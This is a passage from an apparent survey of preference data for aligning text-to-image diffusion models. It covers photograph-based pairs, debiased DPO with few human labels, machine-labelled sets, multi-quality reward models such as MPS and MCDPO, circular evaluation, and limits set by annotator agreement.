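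The choice of losing image also matters. If the loser is a copy of the winner with only the face spoiled, the pair isolates one fault, whereas two separately generated images usually differ in many ways. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, also argue that many existing pairs are redundant, and cite earlier work in which training on a well-chosen 5% of a preference collection beat training on the full set.

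The winning image in a pair may only be the less flawed of the two. This is a stronger objection to training a generator to imitate winners than to DPO, which can in principle teach it to make better images than the winners, as SDXL's gains from mediocre pairs suggest.

Supporters of machine-labelled pairs argue instead that collecting new human votes for every new generator costs too much. Machine-labelled sets can be very large, so these supporters don't have to believe, as supporters of small curated sets do, that a small set is enough. Both groups claim that training needs few new human labels.

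### Photographs as winners

Chen and colleagues built their 512 pairs without asking anyone to compare images. They started from 25,096 professional photographs in HPDv3 and worked in five steps:

1. They dropped photographs with below-average colourfulness, which left 10,475.
2. A saliency network, which finds the parts of a picture that draw the eye, outlined the main subject of each photograph.
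3. A version of SD 1.5 made for repainting redrew the outlined region to fit the caption. It is a weak model, so the subject usually came out worse while the background stayed the same.
4. PickScore scored the photograph and the copy. If the photograph did not lead by at least 0.02, the researchers discarded the pair. This left 4,041 pairs.
5. They ranked these pairs by the PickScore of the photograph and kept the top 512.

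Even without the early filtering, the process would take only about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Training has two stages because photographs look so unlike the generator's own output that DPO on the pairs alone does little. In the first stage, the photograph is the winner and an image the generator has just made is the loser. In the notation of the DPO loss, training lowers (W − W₀) − (L − L₀) until it reaches −0.001, after which that pair no longer affects the update. The second stage is ordinary DPO, with the repainted copies as losers and the generator from the end of the first stage as the reference model.

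The table compares the result with DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. UnifiedReward is another reward model, and DeQA measures technical image quality. The two generators were tested on different prompts, so scores can be compared only within each generator.

| Scorer | SD 1.5, untuned | SD 1.5, human pairs | SD 1.5, photographs | SD 3.5 Medium, untuned | SD 3.5 Medium, human pairs | SD 3.5 Medium, photographs |
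|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.65 | 21.03 | 21.04 | 22.42 | 22.70 | 22.80 |
| ImageReward | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.92 | 3.03 | 3.06 | 3.30 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| HPSv3 | 5.98 | 6.80 | 7.33 | 10.03 | 10.79 | 12.77 |
| DeQA | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.48 | 5.59 | 5.64 | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.55 |

On SD 3.5 Medium, a generator from 2024, DPO on the human votes lowered technical quality from 4.09 to 3.96. This fits the lesser-flaw argument, since the Pick-a-Pic images came from older and weaker generators. But it also means that the small set had better images than the large one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Human votes on recent images might have done better.

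The repainted copies contribute less than the design suggests. On SD 1.5, DPO on the pairs alone raised HPSv3 by 0.13, the first stage alone raised it by 0.85, and the two together raised it by 1.35. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the first stage, which sets photographs against the generator's own fresh images, and the figure of 512 pairs doesn't include those images. Close matching between winner and loser also mattered little, since HPSv3 still rose by 1.11 when the researchers replaced the repainted copies with new images that SD 1.5 made from the captions.

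The same procedure did better on all six scores when popular AI-generated pictures from Civitai, an image-sharing site, replaced the photographs, and the HPSv3 score reached 8.67. This supports using excellent images as winners, whether or not they are photographs. The Civitai pictures also bring human preference back into the data, because the site's users had picked them out by their reactions.

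Increasing the set from 256 to 512 pairs improved most scores, but adding more pairs helped little. Because the researchers ranked the photographs by PickScore, each larger set also included lower-scoring ones. The plateau may therefore reflect falling quality as much as a limit on the benefit of more pairs.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Pham and colleagues use ordinary generated pairs but need fewer human labels. In their main experiment, people label 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, labels all 5,000. On the Pick-a-Pic pairs, Qwen agreed with people about 83% of the time, but its errors are systematic. It tends to favour a consistent style, while people give more weight to photographic realism, so simply pooling the labels would pass some of Qwen's bias on to the generator.

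Their method, debiased DPO, starts with the average loss on the machine labels for all 5,000 pairs. It adds the average loss on the human labels for the 1,250 pairs, then subtracts the average loss on the machine labels for those same 1,250. The last two terms estimate how far the machine labels mislead training. Because the loss is linear in the label, everything reduces to ordinary DPO with an adjusted label, or target:

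target = g + (n / nₗ) · (z − g)

- g is the machine label, from 0 if the first image wins to 1 if the second does.
- z is the human label, either 0 or 1.
- n is the total number of pairs, and nₗ is the number with a human label.

A pair without a human label has the machine label g as its target. With 1,250 human-labelled pairs out of 5,000, n / nₗ is 4. If a pair's machine label is 0.2 and its human label is 1, its target is 0.2 + 4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.4.

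A target of 3.4 makes sense only when averaged with the targets for similar pairs that people did not label. The model can't match it on that one pair, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose four similar pairs each have a machine label of 0.2, and people would choose the second image every time. If people label only one of the four, the average target is (3.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 1, the same as if they had labelled all four.

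The same holds for the pull on the generator. Each pair's pull is its target minus the probability that the generator currently implies for the second image. If that probability is 0.5, the human-labelled pair pulls up by 2.9 and the other three pull down by 0.3 each. The total is 2.0, the same as for four human labels of 1.

This also works when people disagree. If 70% of them would choose the second image, the human-labelled pair has a target of 3.4 seven times in ten and −0.6 three times in ten, and the average over all four pairs is 0.7. In practice, the researchers filled each training batch with equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels. This makes the multiplier 2 and the target in the unanimous example 1.8, but the average of 1.8 and 0.2 is still 1.

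The method is unbiased because the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, so the machine's expected error on them is the same as on the rest, however bad the machine is. The guarantee fails if the sample isn't random, for instance if people label only portraits while the machine errs mostly on logos. It also fails if the machine was trained on the same human labels. The machine would then match those labels closely, and the correction would shrink towards zero while errors on other pairs remained. Pham and colleagues saw a sign of this when the generator labelled pairs for itself. Debiasing raised PickScore by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when Qwen supplied the labels.

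A correction that is right on average can also still hurt a single training run. When the researchers flipped half the machine labels at random, debiased DPO scored 21.65 on PickScore, below the 21.76 from the 1,250 human labels alone. Even a perfect correction only teaches the model what human labels on the same pairs would have taught it, so when both images are flawed, the model still learns to prefer the less flawed one.

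The next table gives the results on Pick-a-Pic pairs. "First place" is the share of prompts on which ImageReward ranked a method's image highest. A fifth method, fine-tuning on winners alone, accounts for the remaining first places.

| Generator and score | 1,250 human labels | Human and machine labels pooled | Debiased DPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
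| SD 1.5, HPSv3 | 4.99 | 5.07 | 5.19 | 5.15 |
| SD 1.5, first place | 16.0% | 19.4% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SDXL, HPSv3 | 6.53 | 6.71 | 6.99 | 7.01 |
| SDXL, first place | 18.7% | 19.6% | 21.9% | 22.2% |

Debiased DPO beat both alternatives with the same number of human labels, and on most scores it came close to full human labelling. The exception was first place on SD 1.5, where it closed only 39% of the gap between pooled labels and full human labelling. Its advantage over pooling was smaller on pairs from HPDv2, where Qwen agreed with people about 93% of the time, so there was less error to correct. The method saved 3,750 human labels in this experiment. The experiment didn't test whether 1,250 labels could replace the millions of votes in a collection like Arena's.

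### Labels from reward models and multimodal models

Other developers do without new human labels altogether. In 2024 Karthik and colleagues had four generators make an image for each of about 58,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Five automatic scorers, including PickScore, ImageReward and a version of HPSv2, then compared the four images, and the share of comparisons that an image won became its score φ. Ranking several images costs almost nothing extra once a machine does the judging, so the researchers adapted DPO to use the whole ranking. Each pair of images i and j gets the weight

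|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/Dᵢ − 1/Dⱼ|, where G = 2^φ − 1 and D = log(1 + rank)

If the four images won 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of their comparisons, the pair of best and worst counts about 18 times as much as the middle pair, whose order the scorers could easily get wrong.

The method raised SDXL's score from 74.65 to 79.26 on DPG-Bench, which tests how faithfully models follow long prompts. Ordinary DPO on the new images reached 78.84, against 75.66 with random labels, so the labels added about three points. DPO on Pick-a-Pic's human votes reached only 76.74, but those votes were on older images, so this isn't a clean comparison of machine and human labels. The method also raised the score of SD3-Medium, which had already been through DPO on human votes, from 0.70 to 0.74 on GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions.

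Most of these scorers were trained on human votes, so their labels indirectly reflect human judgments. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, instead used GPT-4 Vision, a general model that accepts images and text. It scored four images per prompt from 1 to 5 on prompt faithfulness, beauty, freedom from distortion and harmlessness. They used the average scores to build VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million preferences on 179,000 prompts.

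A reward model trained only on VisionPrefer predicted human choices about as well as models trained on human votes. Its accuracy averaged 70.5% across three human-labelled test sets, compared with 70.4% for PickScore and 71.3% for HPSv2, each of which had the advantage of a test set from its own collection. This is good evidence that a general multimodal model can replace human votes in training a reward model of that generation, though doing so took more than a million labels.

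### Pairs from altered captions and damaged winners

In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) keep one image and vary the caption, because a false caption is easier to write than a convincingly worse image is to make. A language model edits the true caption, for example by changing "inside" to "outside" or three trees to five. The loss has the same form as DPO's, but both errors are measured on the same image, and training lowers the error under the true caption relative to the error under the false one. Image quality deteriorated at first, and the researchers had to cap the false caption's term in the loss to keep training stable.

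They first fine-tuned SD 1.5 on a million captioned images and then applied the caption pairs. On PartiPrompts, a varied set of test prompts, ImageReward scored the final model's images higher than the original SD 1.5's on 78.8% of prompts. Fine-tuning alone reached 73.8%, so most of the improvement came from the captioned images, and the caption pairs added five percentage points.

A second experiment used only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the win rate was 75.8% with altered captions and 63.6% with DPO on the usual pairs, again according to ImageReward. This version needs no losing images, but it still depends on human votes to identify the winners. An altered caption also carries no information about beauty, so the method is better suited to teaching prompt faithfulness.

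Bansal and colleagues instead expand a small human-labelled set. They take the winners from 7,459 pairs and make 100 damaged copies of each, using random chains of 3 to 11 operations such as blurring, warping, adding noise and erasing regions. They then plot every copy in two dimensions, using its scores from ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. They discard copies too close to the original, cluster the rest, and keep a varied selection from each cluster as losers.

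On Pick-a-Pic prompts, SDXL trained on the expanded set had an average win rate of 73.7% over the untuned version across five automatic scores. Training on the original 7,459 pairs gave 47.3%, slightly worse than no training. Keeping every damaged copy gave 70.4%, so the selection step added about three points. The kind of damage mattered far more. Training with losers made by AugMix, a standard recipe for mild image alterations, gave a win rate of only 20%. Many of these losers looked almost the same as the winner, so DPO was pushing the generator away from good images. Chen and colleagues found their results much less sensitive to how they made the loser, but all their alternatives produced visibly worse pictures.

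### Training and grading with the same votes

The low label counts leave out the human choices used to train the scorer that selected the data. Chen and colleagues used PickScore to choose their photographs, and Pham and colleagues used it to choose their 5,000 pairs. PickScore was trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices.

| Method | Human labels used directly | Where other human votes enter the data | New human judges |
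|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Chen and colleagues | None | PickScore filters and ranks the pairs | 18 people |
| Debiased DPO, Pham and colleagues | 1,250 | PickScore selects the 5,000 pairs | About 20 people |
| Ranked images, Karthik and colleagues | None | Reward models supply the labels | Users, on 450 prompts |
| VisionPrefer, Wu and colleagues | None | None directly | 3 people |
| Altered captions, Xian and colleagues | None | Votes choose the winners in the second experiment | None in the main results |
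| Damaged winners, Bansal and colleagues | 7,459 | ImageReward helps to choose the losers | 3 people |

The same scorers then grade the results, which makes the evaluation partly circular. Grading with a different scorer only partly fixes this. Suppose PickScore measures q + b + u, where q is real quality, b is a bias in the votes and u is a quirk specific to PickScore. ImageReward measures q + b + v, with the same bias but a different quirk, v. Selecting data with PickScore raises q, b and u together. Grading with ImageReward removes the effect of u, but a rise in b still looks like a rise in quality.

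Bansal and colleagues address the first problem by reporting win rates from scorers that weren't used to choose the losing images. On SDXL the win rate was 87.6% by HPSv2 and 69.6% by PickScore, so the gain isn't limited to ImageReward's scores. But all three scorers were trained on people's choices between images from a similar generation of models, so they may share a bias.

The photograph study has a less obvious overlap. Its largest gains are on HPSv3, which was trained on HPDv3, the collection that supplied the photographs. HPSv3 may therefore favour images that resemble them. Chen and colleagues also ran their method on SD 1.5 without filtering. The gain in HPSv3 was still 0.93, but the gain in ImageReward fell from 0.22 to 0.06 and in PickScore from 0.39 to 0.23. In that comparison, DPO on human votes was ahead on three of the six scores. Photographs help without PickScore's selection,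 but the claim that the method matches 851,000 human labels depends partly on that selection.

Pham and colleagues reply that they used PickScore only to choose the pool, not to label it, and that every method trained on the same pool. This is a fair defence of the comparison between methods, but it doesn't settle how many human labels the approach needs. Their rerun on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs is more useful for that question. On SD 1.5, debiased DPO ranked first by ImageReward on 28.7% of prompts, compared with 23.1% for pooled labels and 29.1% for full human labelling. Its PickScore advantage over pooling shrank from 0.20 to 0.06. The method therefore still saves labels when PickScore doesn't choose the pairs, but the benefit is harder to see on some scores.

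When Pham and colleagues enlarged the fully human-labelled set from 5,000 towards 100,000 pairs, the generator's PickScore fell. This seems to favour small sets, but the result is especially circular because they had added the pairs in order of PickScore, so each enlargement brought in lower-scoring pairs. People might have judged the larger sets differently.

### What new human judges preferred

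New judges can remove at least part of this circularity. In the photograph study, 18 participants compared images from SD 3.5 Medium on 60 prompts, 15 in each of four styles, and the majority vote decided each prompt. They preferred the photograph-trained version to both the untuned generator and the version trained with DPO on human votes. In anime and concept art, where training on photographs might be expected to hurt, it won 22 of 30 prompts against the untuned generator and 19 of 30 against DPO. The first result is unlikely to be chance, but the second is weaker evidence because a fair coin gives at least 19 heads in 30 tosses about one time in ten.

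Human raters compared debiased DPO with each alternative on around 800 image pairs. Excluding ties, they preferred it to training on pooled labels 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall, while the 53.4% for prompt faithfulness was within the margin of error. It lost slightly to training on all 5,000 human labels, with 46.0% of overall preferences. That result was only just outside the margin of error, but the two methods had scored about the same on PickScore and HPSv3, so these metrics may not have detected a small benefit of full human labelling.

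VisionPrefer offers the most direct human-judged comparison of machine-labelled and human-labelled sets. Three annotators compared the original SD 1.5 with versions trained with DPO on each set. Across three groups of prompts, the version trained on the machine-labelled VisionPrefer set beat the original in 59.0% to 59.4% of comparisons, and the version trained on the human-labelled Pick-a-Pic set beat it in 58.2% to 59.4%. The differences between the two versions are well within what chance would produce. The two sets also contain different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. For each prompt, each generator made 64 images and a reward model chose the three that annotators saw, which could hide differences between the generators.

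The damaged winners have the largest effect. Three annotators ranked images from untuned SDXL, SDXL trained on the original 7,459 pairs, and SDXL trained on the expanded set. They ranked the expanded version first 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the prompts, against 33% by chance. Users also preferred Karthik and colleagues' version of SDXL, trained on ranked images, to one trained with DPO on Pick-a-Pic's votes. These studies show that constructed pairs and machine labels can improve on a small or old human-labelled set. None of them included a human comparison with a generator trained on millions of votes about recent images.

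## The case for judging each quality separately

Most of the collections described so far store only one verdict for each pair, though an annotator may weigh an image's beauty, its faithfulness to the prompt and the number of fingers on each hand. Suppose a prompt asks for three apples on a blue plate. In one pair, the annotator chooses a beautifully lit picture with four apples over a drab one with three. In another, the annotator chooses a drab picture with three apples over a beautiful one with four. Beauty decided the first choice and the apple count decided the second, but the dataset stores the same label for both.

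Supporters of separate judgments argue that a vote records only which image won, so no later method can recover the reason from it. This is true of a single vote. With many votes, a developer could estimate how much beauty and faithfulness each count on average, but only with a separate measure of each quality, which is what the supporters want to collect.

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in DPO. A merged label treats an image's score as a weighted sum of its qualities. If the winner is worse on one quality, training pushes the generator the wrong way on that quality, as when the first pair above teaches it to draw four apples.

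Kirstain and colleagues noticed something similar in their own reward model, PickScore. It often chose a prettier image than the original CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less faithfully. They based this on examples and did not measure how often it happened.

People's overall verdicts may not reflect whether an image contains the requested objects. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images overall and on six separate qualities. The overall ratings correlated strongly with the ratings for every quality except whether the image contained the requested objects. People may care little about missing objects, or both images may usually have contained the requested objects, leaving little difference to judge.

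### What annotators record instead

The simplest alternative is to ask two questions. For HPDv3++, the collection behind the reward model *HPSv3++*, annotators picked the best and worst of six images for each prompt, once for text-following and once for aesthetic quality. Each pick of best and worst formed a winner–loser pair for that quality. However, "aesthetic quality" included anatomy, physical plausibility and visible artifacts as well as lighting and composition, so this label still mixes beauty with correctness. Under the guidelines, serious structural errors do at least outweigh milder flaws, and an image with a collapsed body can't be the best.

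Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, had annotators judge images on aesthetics, detail, alignment with the prompt and overall quality. Detail covers textures and distorted faces, hands and limbs, so anatomy is judged separately from aesthetics. They collected 918,315 pairs from nine generators, and three annotators judged each pair. Each annotator gave both images 1 to 5 points on each quality, and the image with more points was counted as the preferred one. In total, 170 annotators made about 11 million comparisons, judging an average of roughly 16,000 pairs each.

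Judging graphic design requires a longer list of qualities. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers ranked the output of four generators on nine criteria, including typography, layout and colour harmony.

The most detailed design records where an image is wrong. In Liang, He and colleagues (2023), *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, three people annotated each of about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. They clicked on parts of the image that looked wrong or didn't match the prompt, with each click marking a small disc, and on words in the prompt that the image didn't reflect. They then scored plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the marked regions and the scores, and took a majority vote on the words.

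Marked regions show where an image needs repair, which a score alone cannot do. Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict the marks, then had Muse, a Google generator, repaint only the predicted faulty regions. They also fine-tuned Muse on images with high predicted plausibility. Six people compared images from the original and fine-tuned versions of Muse on 100 prompts, and found the fine-tuned version more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. Missed words were harder to predict, and the prediction model found only about a third of those that annotators had marked.

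### Training a scorer on a named quality

A developer could train a separate reward model for each quality. Zhang and colleagues instead trained one network, MPS, that receives the name of a quality along with the image and the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. A list of words stands for each quality. The list for aesthetics includes "light", "color" and "tone", and the list for detail includes "face", "hands" and "texture".
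2. The network compares the list with every word in the prompt and masks the prompt words that have little to do with it. In one example, aesthetics kept words such as "pink" and "bright", while alignment kept "pink suit" and "inside".
3. Each part of the image is matched only against the remaining words.
4. The network turns the result into a score r(x, c, k) for image x, prompt c and quality k.

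The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from before, added up over the qualities:

loss = sum over k of −log σ( r(winner on k, c, k) − r(loser on k, c, k) )

The winner can differ from one quality to the next. The beautiful picture with four apples wins on aesthetics and loses on alignment, and the network can learn both results because k identifies the quality being judged.

The table shows how often several scorers picked the image that annotators preferred on each quality. The scorers in the first four rows give one score covering all qualities.

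| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS network without the mask | 74.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| A separate network for each quality | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |

The mask barely changes accuracy on the overall verdict, but it raises accuracy on detail by 26 points. A score that predicts overall verdicts fairly well can therefore be nearly useless for spotting a distorted hand. The benefit on aesthetics and alignment is smaller than it looks, because older single-purpose scorers were already within about a point of MPS. The separate labels helped most on detail, where none of the older scorers did well.

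### Combining the qualities again

A generator usually trains on a single signal, so a developer with separate scores has to combine them, most simply with a weighted sum. Suppose image A scores 3 for beauty and 1 for faithfulness, and image B scores 1.5 and 2. With equal weights, A wins by 4 to 3.5, but if faithfulness counts double, B wins by 5.5 to 5. The developer now makes the trade-off that each voter used to make privately. This trade-off is visible and adjustable, but the labels don't determine the right weights. Even with equal weights, the qualities on which annotators agree more dominate the sum, because their Bradley–Terry scores are more spread out.

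*HPSv3++* merges the two sets of labels again by training one score on both. If an image is the best of six for beauty and the worst for text-following, the beauty label pushes that score up and the text-following label pushes it down.

Jang and colleagues train the generator to distinguish between the qualities. Their method, MCDPO, gives the generator a list of results for each training pair, such as "win" for beauty and "lose" for faithfulness. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with this list as an extra input. Training also uses each pair a second time, with the images swapped and every result reversed. To make a new image, the user asks for "win" on every quality, and the sampler steers away from what the generator has learned to associate with "lose".

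The test used SD 1.5 and 18% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs. The preference labels came from the original human vote and four automatic scorers: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. The table shows win rates over the untuned generator. ImageReward and MPS were not used for labelling, so their win rates are a fairer test.

| Training | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
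| DPO on the human vote | 62.6% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| DPO on pairs without conflicts | 84.1% | 62.8% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| MCDPO | 91.8% | 57.6% | 82.9% | 76.7% |
| MCDPO without dropout | 96.0% | 49.2% | 79.2% | 77.1% |

The last row shows how learning an easy quality can keep the generator from learning a hard one. Once beauty alone separates the winner from the loser, the loss is close to zero and training does little to teach the generator faithfulness. Measured by CLIP, its images matched their prompts no better than the untuned generator's. MCDPO counters this with dropout, which randomly replaces some results with "tie" during training. Asking for a tie on beauty during the first 25 denoising steps, which settle the layout, and a win during the last 25 also helped. This raised the CLIP win rate to 59.6%, still slightly below plain DPO's.

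Discarding the pairs with conflicting results did nearly as well as MCDPO on the two fairer judges and better on CLIP, but it removed 82% of the pairs. Many of the conflicts were probably scorer errors, since four scorers guessing at random would all match the human vote only one time in 16. The discarded pairs were still useful to a method that could handle the conflicts. When trained only on conflicting pairs, MCDPO averaged 77.0% across six scorers, compared with 59.0% for DPO.

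This is good evidence for judging the qualities separately, but not for paying people to do the judging, because machines supplied all the separate labels and people did not judge the resulting images.

### How the form of the question affects agreement

Separate questions are useful only if annotators can answer them consistently. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, suspected that annotators often disagree because the answer format doesn't suit the quality being judged. Six annotators with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning judged images from three generators, using 30 prompts for each kind of quality. They judged single images, but a developer could turn such judgments into preference pairs by comparing the results for two images.

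The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when their answers are shuffled at random among the images. An alpha of 0.39 means that annotators disagreed 61% as much as they would have by chance. The brackets in the table show 95% intervals, which the researchers calculated by randomly resampling the data many times and recomputing alpha each time.

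| Quality | Standard format | Alpha | Matched format | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) | Painting over the faulty region | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) |
| Text in the image | Yes or no | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) | Marking each word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) |
| Styles, landmarks and named characters or products | Yes, no or unsure | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) | Rating similarity to three reference pictures | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) |

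The intervals are wide because each row is based on about 90 images and six people. The artifact interval for painting is especially wide, probably because most images had little to paint, so a few badly damaged ones had a large effect on alpha. The two artifact intervals still don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals in the last row do overlap, and the clearer benefit of reference pictures there was that "unsure" answers fell from 63% without them to 2.5% with them.

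Eldesokey and colleagues calculated the 0.82 figure from the share of each image that annotators painted, so two annotators who painted different regions of the same size would agree perfectly. The share is also a poor measure of how serious a fault is, since a sixth finger covers far less of the picture than a blurred wall. In a later comparison, four generators all scored between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1 on artifacts, so the scores barely distinguish them. Painting probably makes people more consistent about how much of an image is faulty, but a preference label also needs to reflect how much the fault matters.

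### Qualities that machines judge badly

If machines could supply the separate labels, the extra questions would cost little. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this on images for which they knew or could estimate the correct labels. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D human body, half the time with joints bent in impossible ways. A human evaluator distinguished possible from impossible poses 78.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, when guessing would give 50%. The models often rejected energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a football. A smaller model trained specifically for the task reached only 57.6%.

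Other qualities were easier for machines. The human scored 99% on judging whether one object was above, below or beside another as the prompt required, compared with 91.2% for the specially trained model and 75.2% for GPT-4o. The trained model slightly beat the human at recognising a style, by 81.8% to 79%. The general models date from 2024 and current ones may do much better, but the results show why a developer should check a machine judge on each quality. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched people's overall ratings about as well as dedicated reward models did, and that result did not reveal its failure on anatomy.

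This matters for HPDv3++, whose team used two models to clean the human labels. They ran Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and the older reward model HPSv3 on every pair, and discarded the pair if both outputs contradicted the human label. This cut the text-following set from 145,000 pairs to 95,000 and the aesthetic set from 164,000 to 117,000.

The team regards the discarded labels as noise, but the paper's own figures cast doubt on HPSv3, one of the two judges. HPSv3 agreed with about 73% of the text-following labels and 75% of the aesthetic labels in the cleaned test data, and by definition it disagreed with every discarded label. If the test data are typical, it therefore agreed with only about 48% of the original text-following labels and 53% of the aesthetic ones, which is roughly chance. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have recorded faults that neither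 model could detect. The test pairs went through the same filter, so the new reward model's accuracy of 88.1% on text-following and 79.1% on aesthetics probably overstates its performance.

### Cost, halo effects and missing qualities

The most practical objection is the time each pair takes. Liang and colleagues needed 27 annotators and about 3,000 hours, with three annotators spending a combined ten minutes on each image. If a simple vote takes ten seconds, the same hours would yield more than a million votes. Rating a few qualities should take much less time than marking regions, because the annotator has already studied both images, but none of these papers compares simple votes with detailed judgments using equal annotator time. A developer could collect simple votes for most pairs and detailed judgments for a small sample.

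Another worry is the halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality affects a person's judgment of the others. An annotator who loves the lighting may overlook the extra apple, and the separate labels would then match the overall verdict. This could explain the correlations that Parthasarathy and colleagues found, because the same person rated every quality of a pair. The qualities could also be related in the images themselves, since a deformed hand is both an anatomical error and an artifact. Having different people judge each quality would help distinguish these explanations.

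Zhang and colleagues' results are fairly good evidence that their annotators didn't simply repeat the overall verdict when they judged detail. If they had, a scorer that predicted the overall votes would have predicted the detail votes equally well. Instead, the network without the mask predicted 74.1% of the overall votes and 58.8% of the detail votes. The detail votes weren't just noise either, because MPS predicted 85.2% of them. Liang and colleagues' procedure may also reduce halo effects, since annotators had to mark the faults before they gave any scores. But marking has its own bias, because their annotators marked more faces and hands than necessary, and the team had to keep reminding them to be less picky.

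Separate questions don't remove a bias within a quality, such as a preference for attractive faces when judging beauty. They also miss any quality that nobody listed. Liang and colleagues included an "other" category for unexpected faults, but annotators have no obvious place to mark an object that is missing from the picture. A list made for photographs may leave out typography and layout. Zhu and colleagues found that existing reward models and vision-language judges failed to reach majority agreement with their designers, while a small network trained on the designers' own rankings came much closer to the level of a single designer. Developers can write a new list for each field, or a checklist for each prompt, but they still have to know what to ask. They can check for gaps by also collecting an overall vote. If people repeatedly prefer images that lose on every listed quality, the list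 is missing something they care about.

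## Whether annotators disagree by mistake or by taste

A winner–loser pair records one person's choice, and another person might have chosen the other image. If the first person made a mistake, a developer should correct the label or outvote it with labels from other annotators. If the two people have different tastes, doing so deletes a real preference. Researchers have published several agreement rates, all consistent with either explanation.

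### How often people agree

In ImageReward's data, Xu and colleagues found that two hired annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time, but with a spread of 11 points either way, so this is weak evidence that they were more consistent than the annotators.

Outsiders who tried to match Pick-a-Pic users' choices scored 68.0% on Kirstain and colleagues' tie-adjusted measure, where guessing would score 56.8%. They therefore closed 26% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, compared with 31% for ImageReward's annotators. Some of the outsiders' errors probably came from not knowing what the user had in mind rather than from carelessness or taste.

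Agreement between annotators depends heavily on which images they compare. Wu and colleagues broke down the agreement in HPDv2's test data by generator. Annotators agreed 61.6% of the time when comparing VQGAN+CLIP with FuseDream, which are similar in quality, and 93.1% of the time when comparing SD 2.0 with GLIDE, which differ greatly. They agreed 65.8% of the time when comparing SD 2.0 images with real photographs. As generators improve and more pairs are evenly matched, agreement should fall even if annotators are as careful as before.

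### The limit on predicting one person's choice

Disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose a share p of annotators would choose image A. Two annotators picked at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A scorer that doesn't know who is voting does best by always naming the more popular image. Its accuracy is then p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Solving the equation for that number gives

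highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

With an agreement of 0.653, the square root is √0.306 ≈ 0.553, and the ceiling is 77.7%, or about 78%.

This calculation assumes that annotators vote independently, that nobody declares a tie, and that the scorer predicts the vote of a random member of the same pool of people. It also assumes that every pair divides people to the same degree. If some pairs are more divisive than others, the ceiling on the scorer's accuracy is lower. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on 30.6% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest. Two annotators then agree 0.306 + 0.694/2 = 65.3% of the time, and the best possible scorer is also right only 65.3% of the time. The table gives both ends of the range.

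| Comparison | Agreement | Ceiling if pairs differ as much as possible | Ceiling if all pairs are equally divisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, two annotators | 65.3% | 65.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageReward, two researchers | 71.2% | 71.2% | 82.6% |
| HPDv2, VQGAN+CLIP against FuseDream | 61.6% | 61.6% | 74.1% |
| HPDv2, SD 2.0 against GLIDE | 93.1% | 93.1% | 96.4% |

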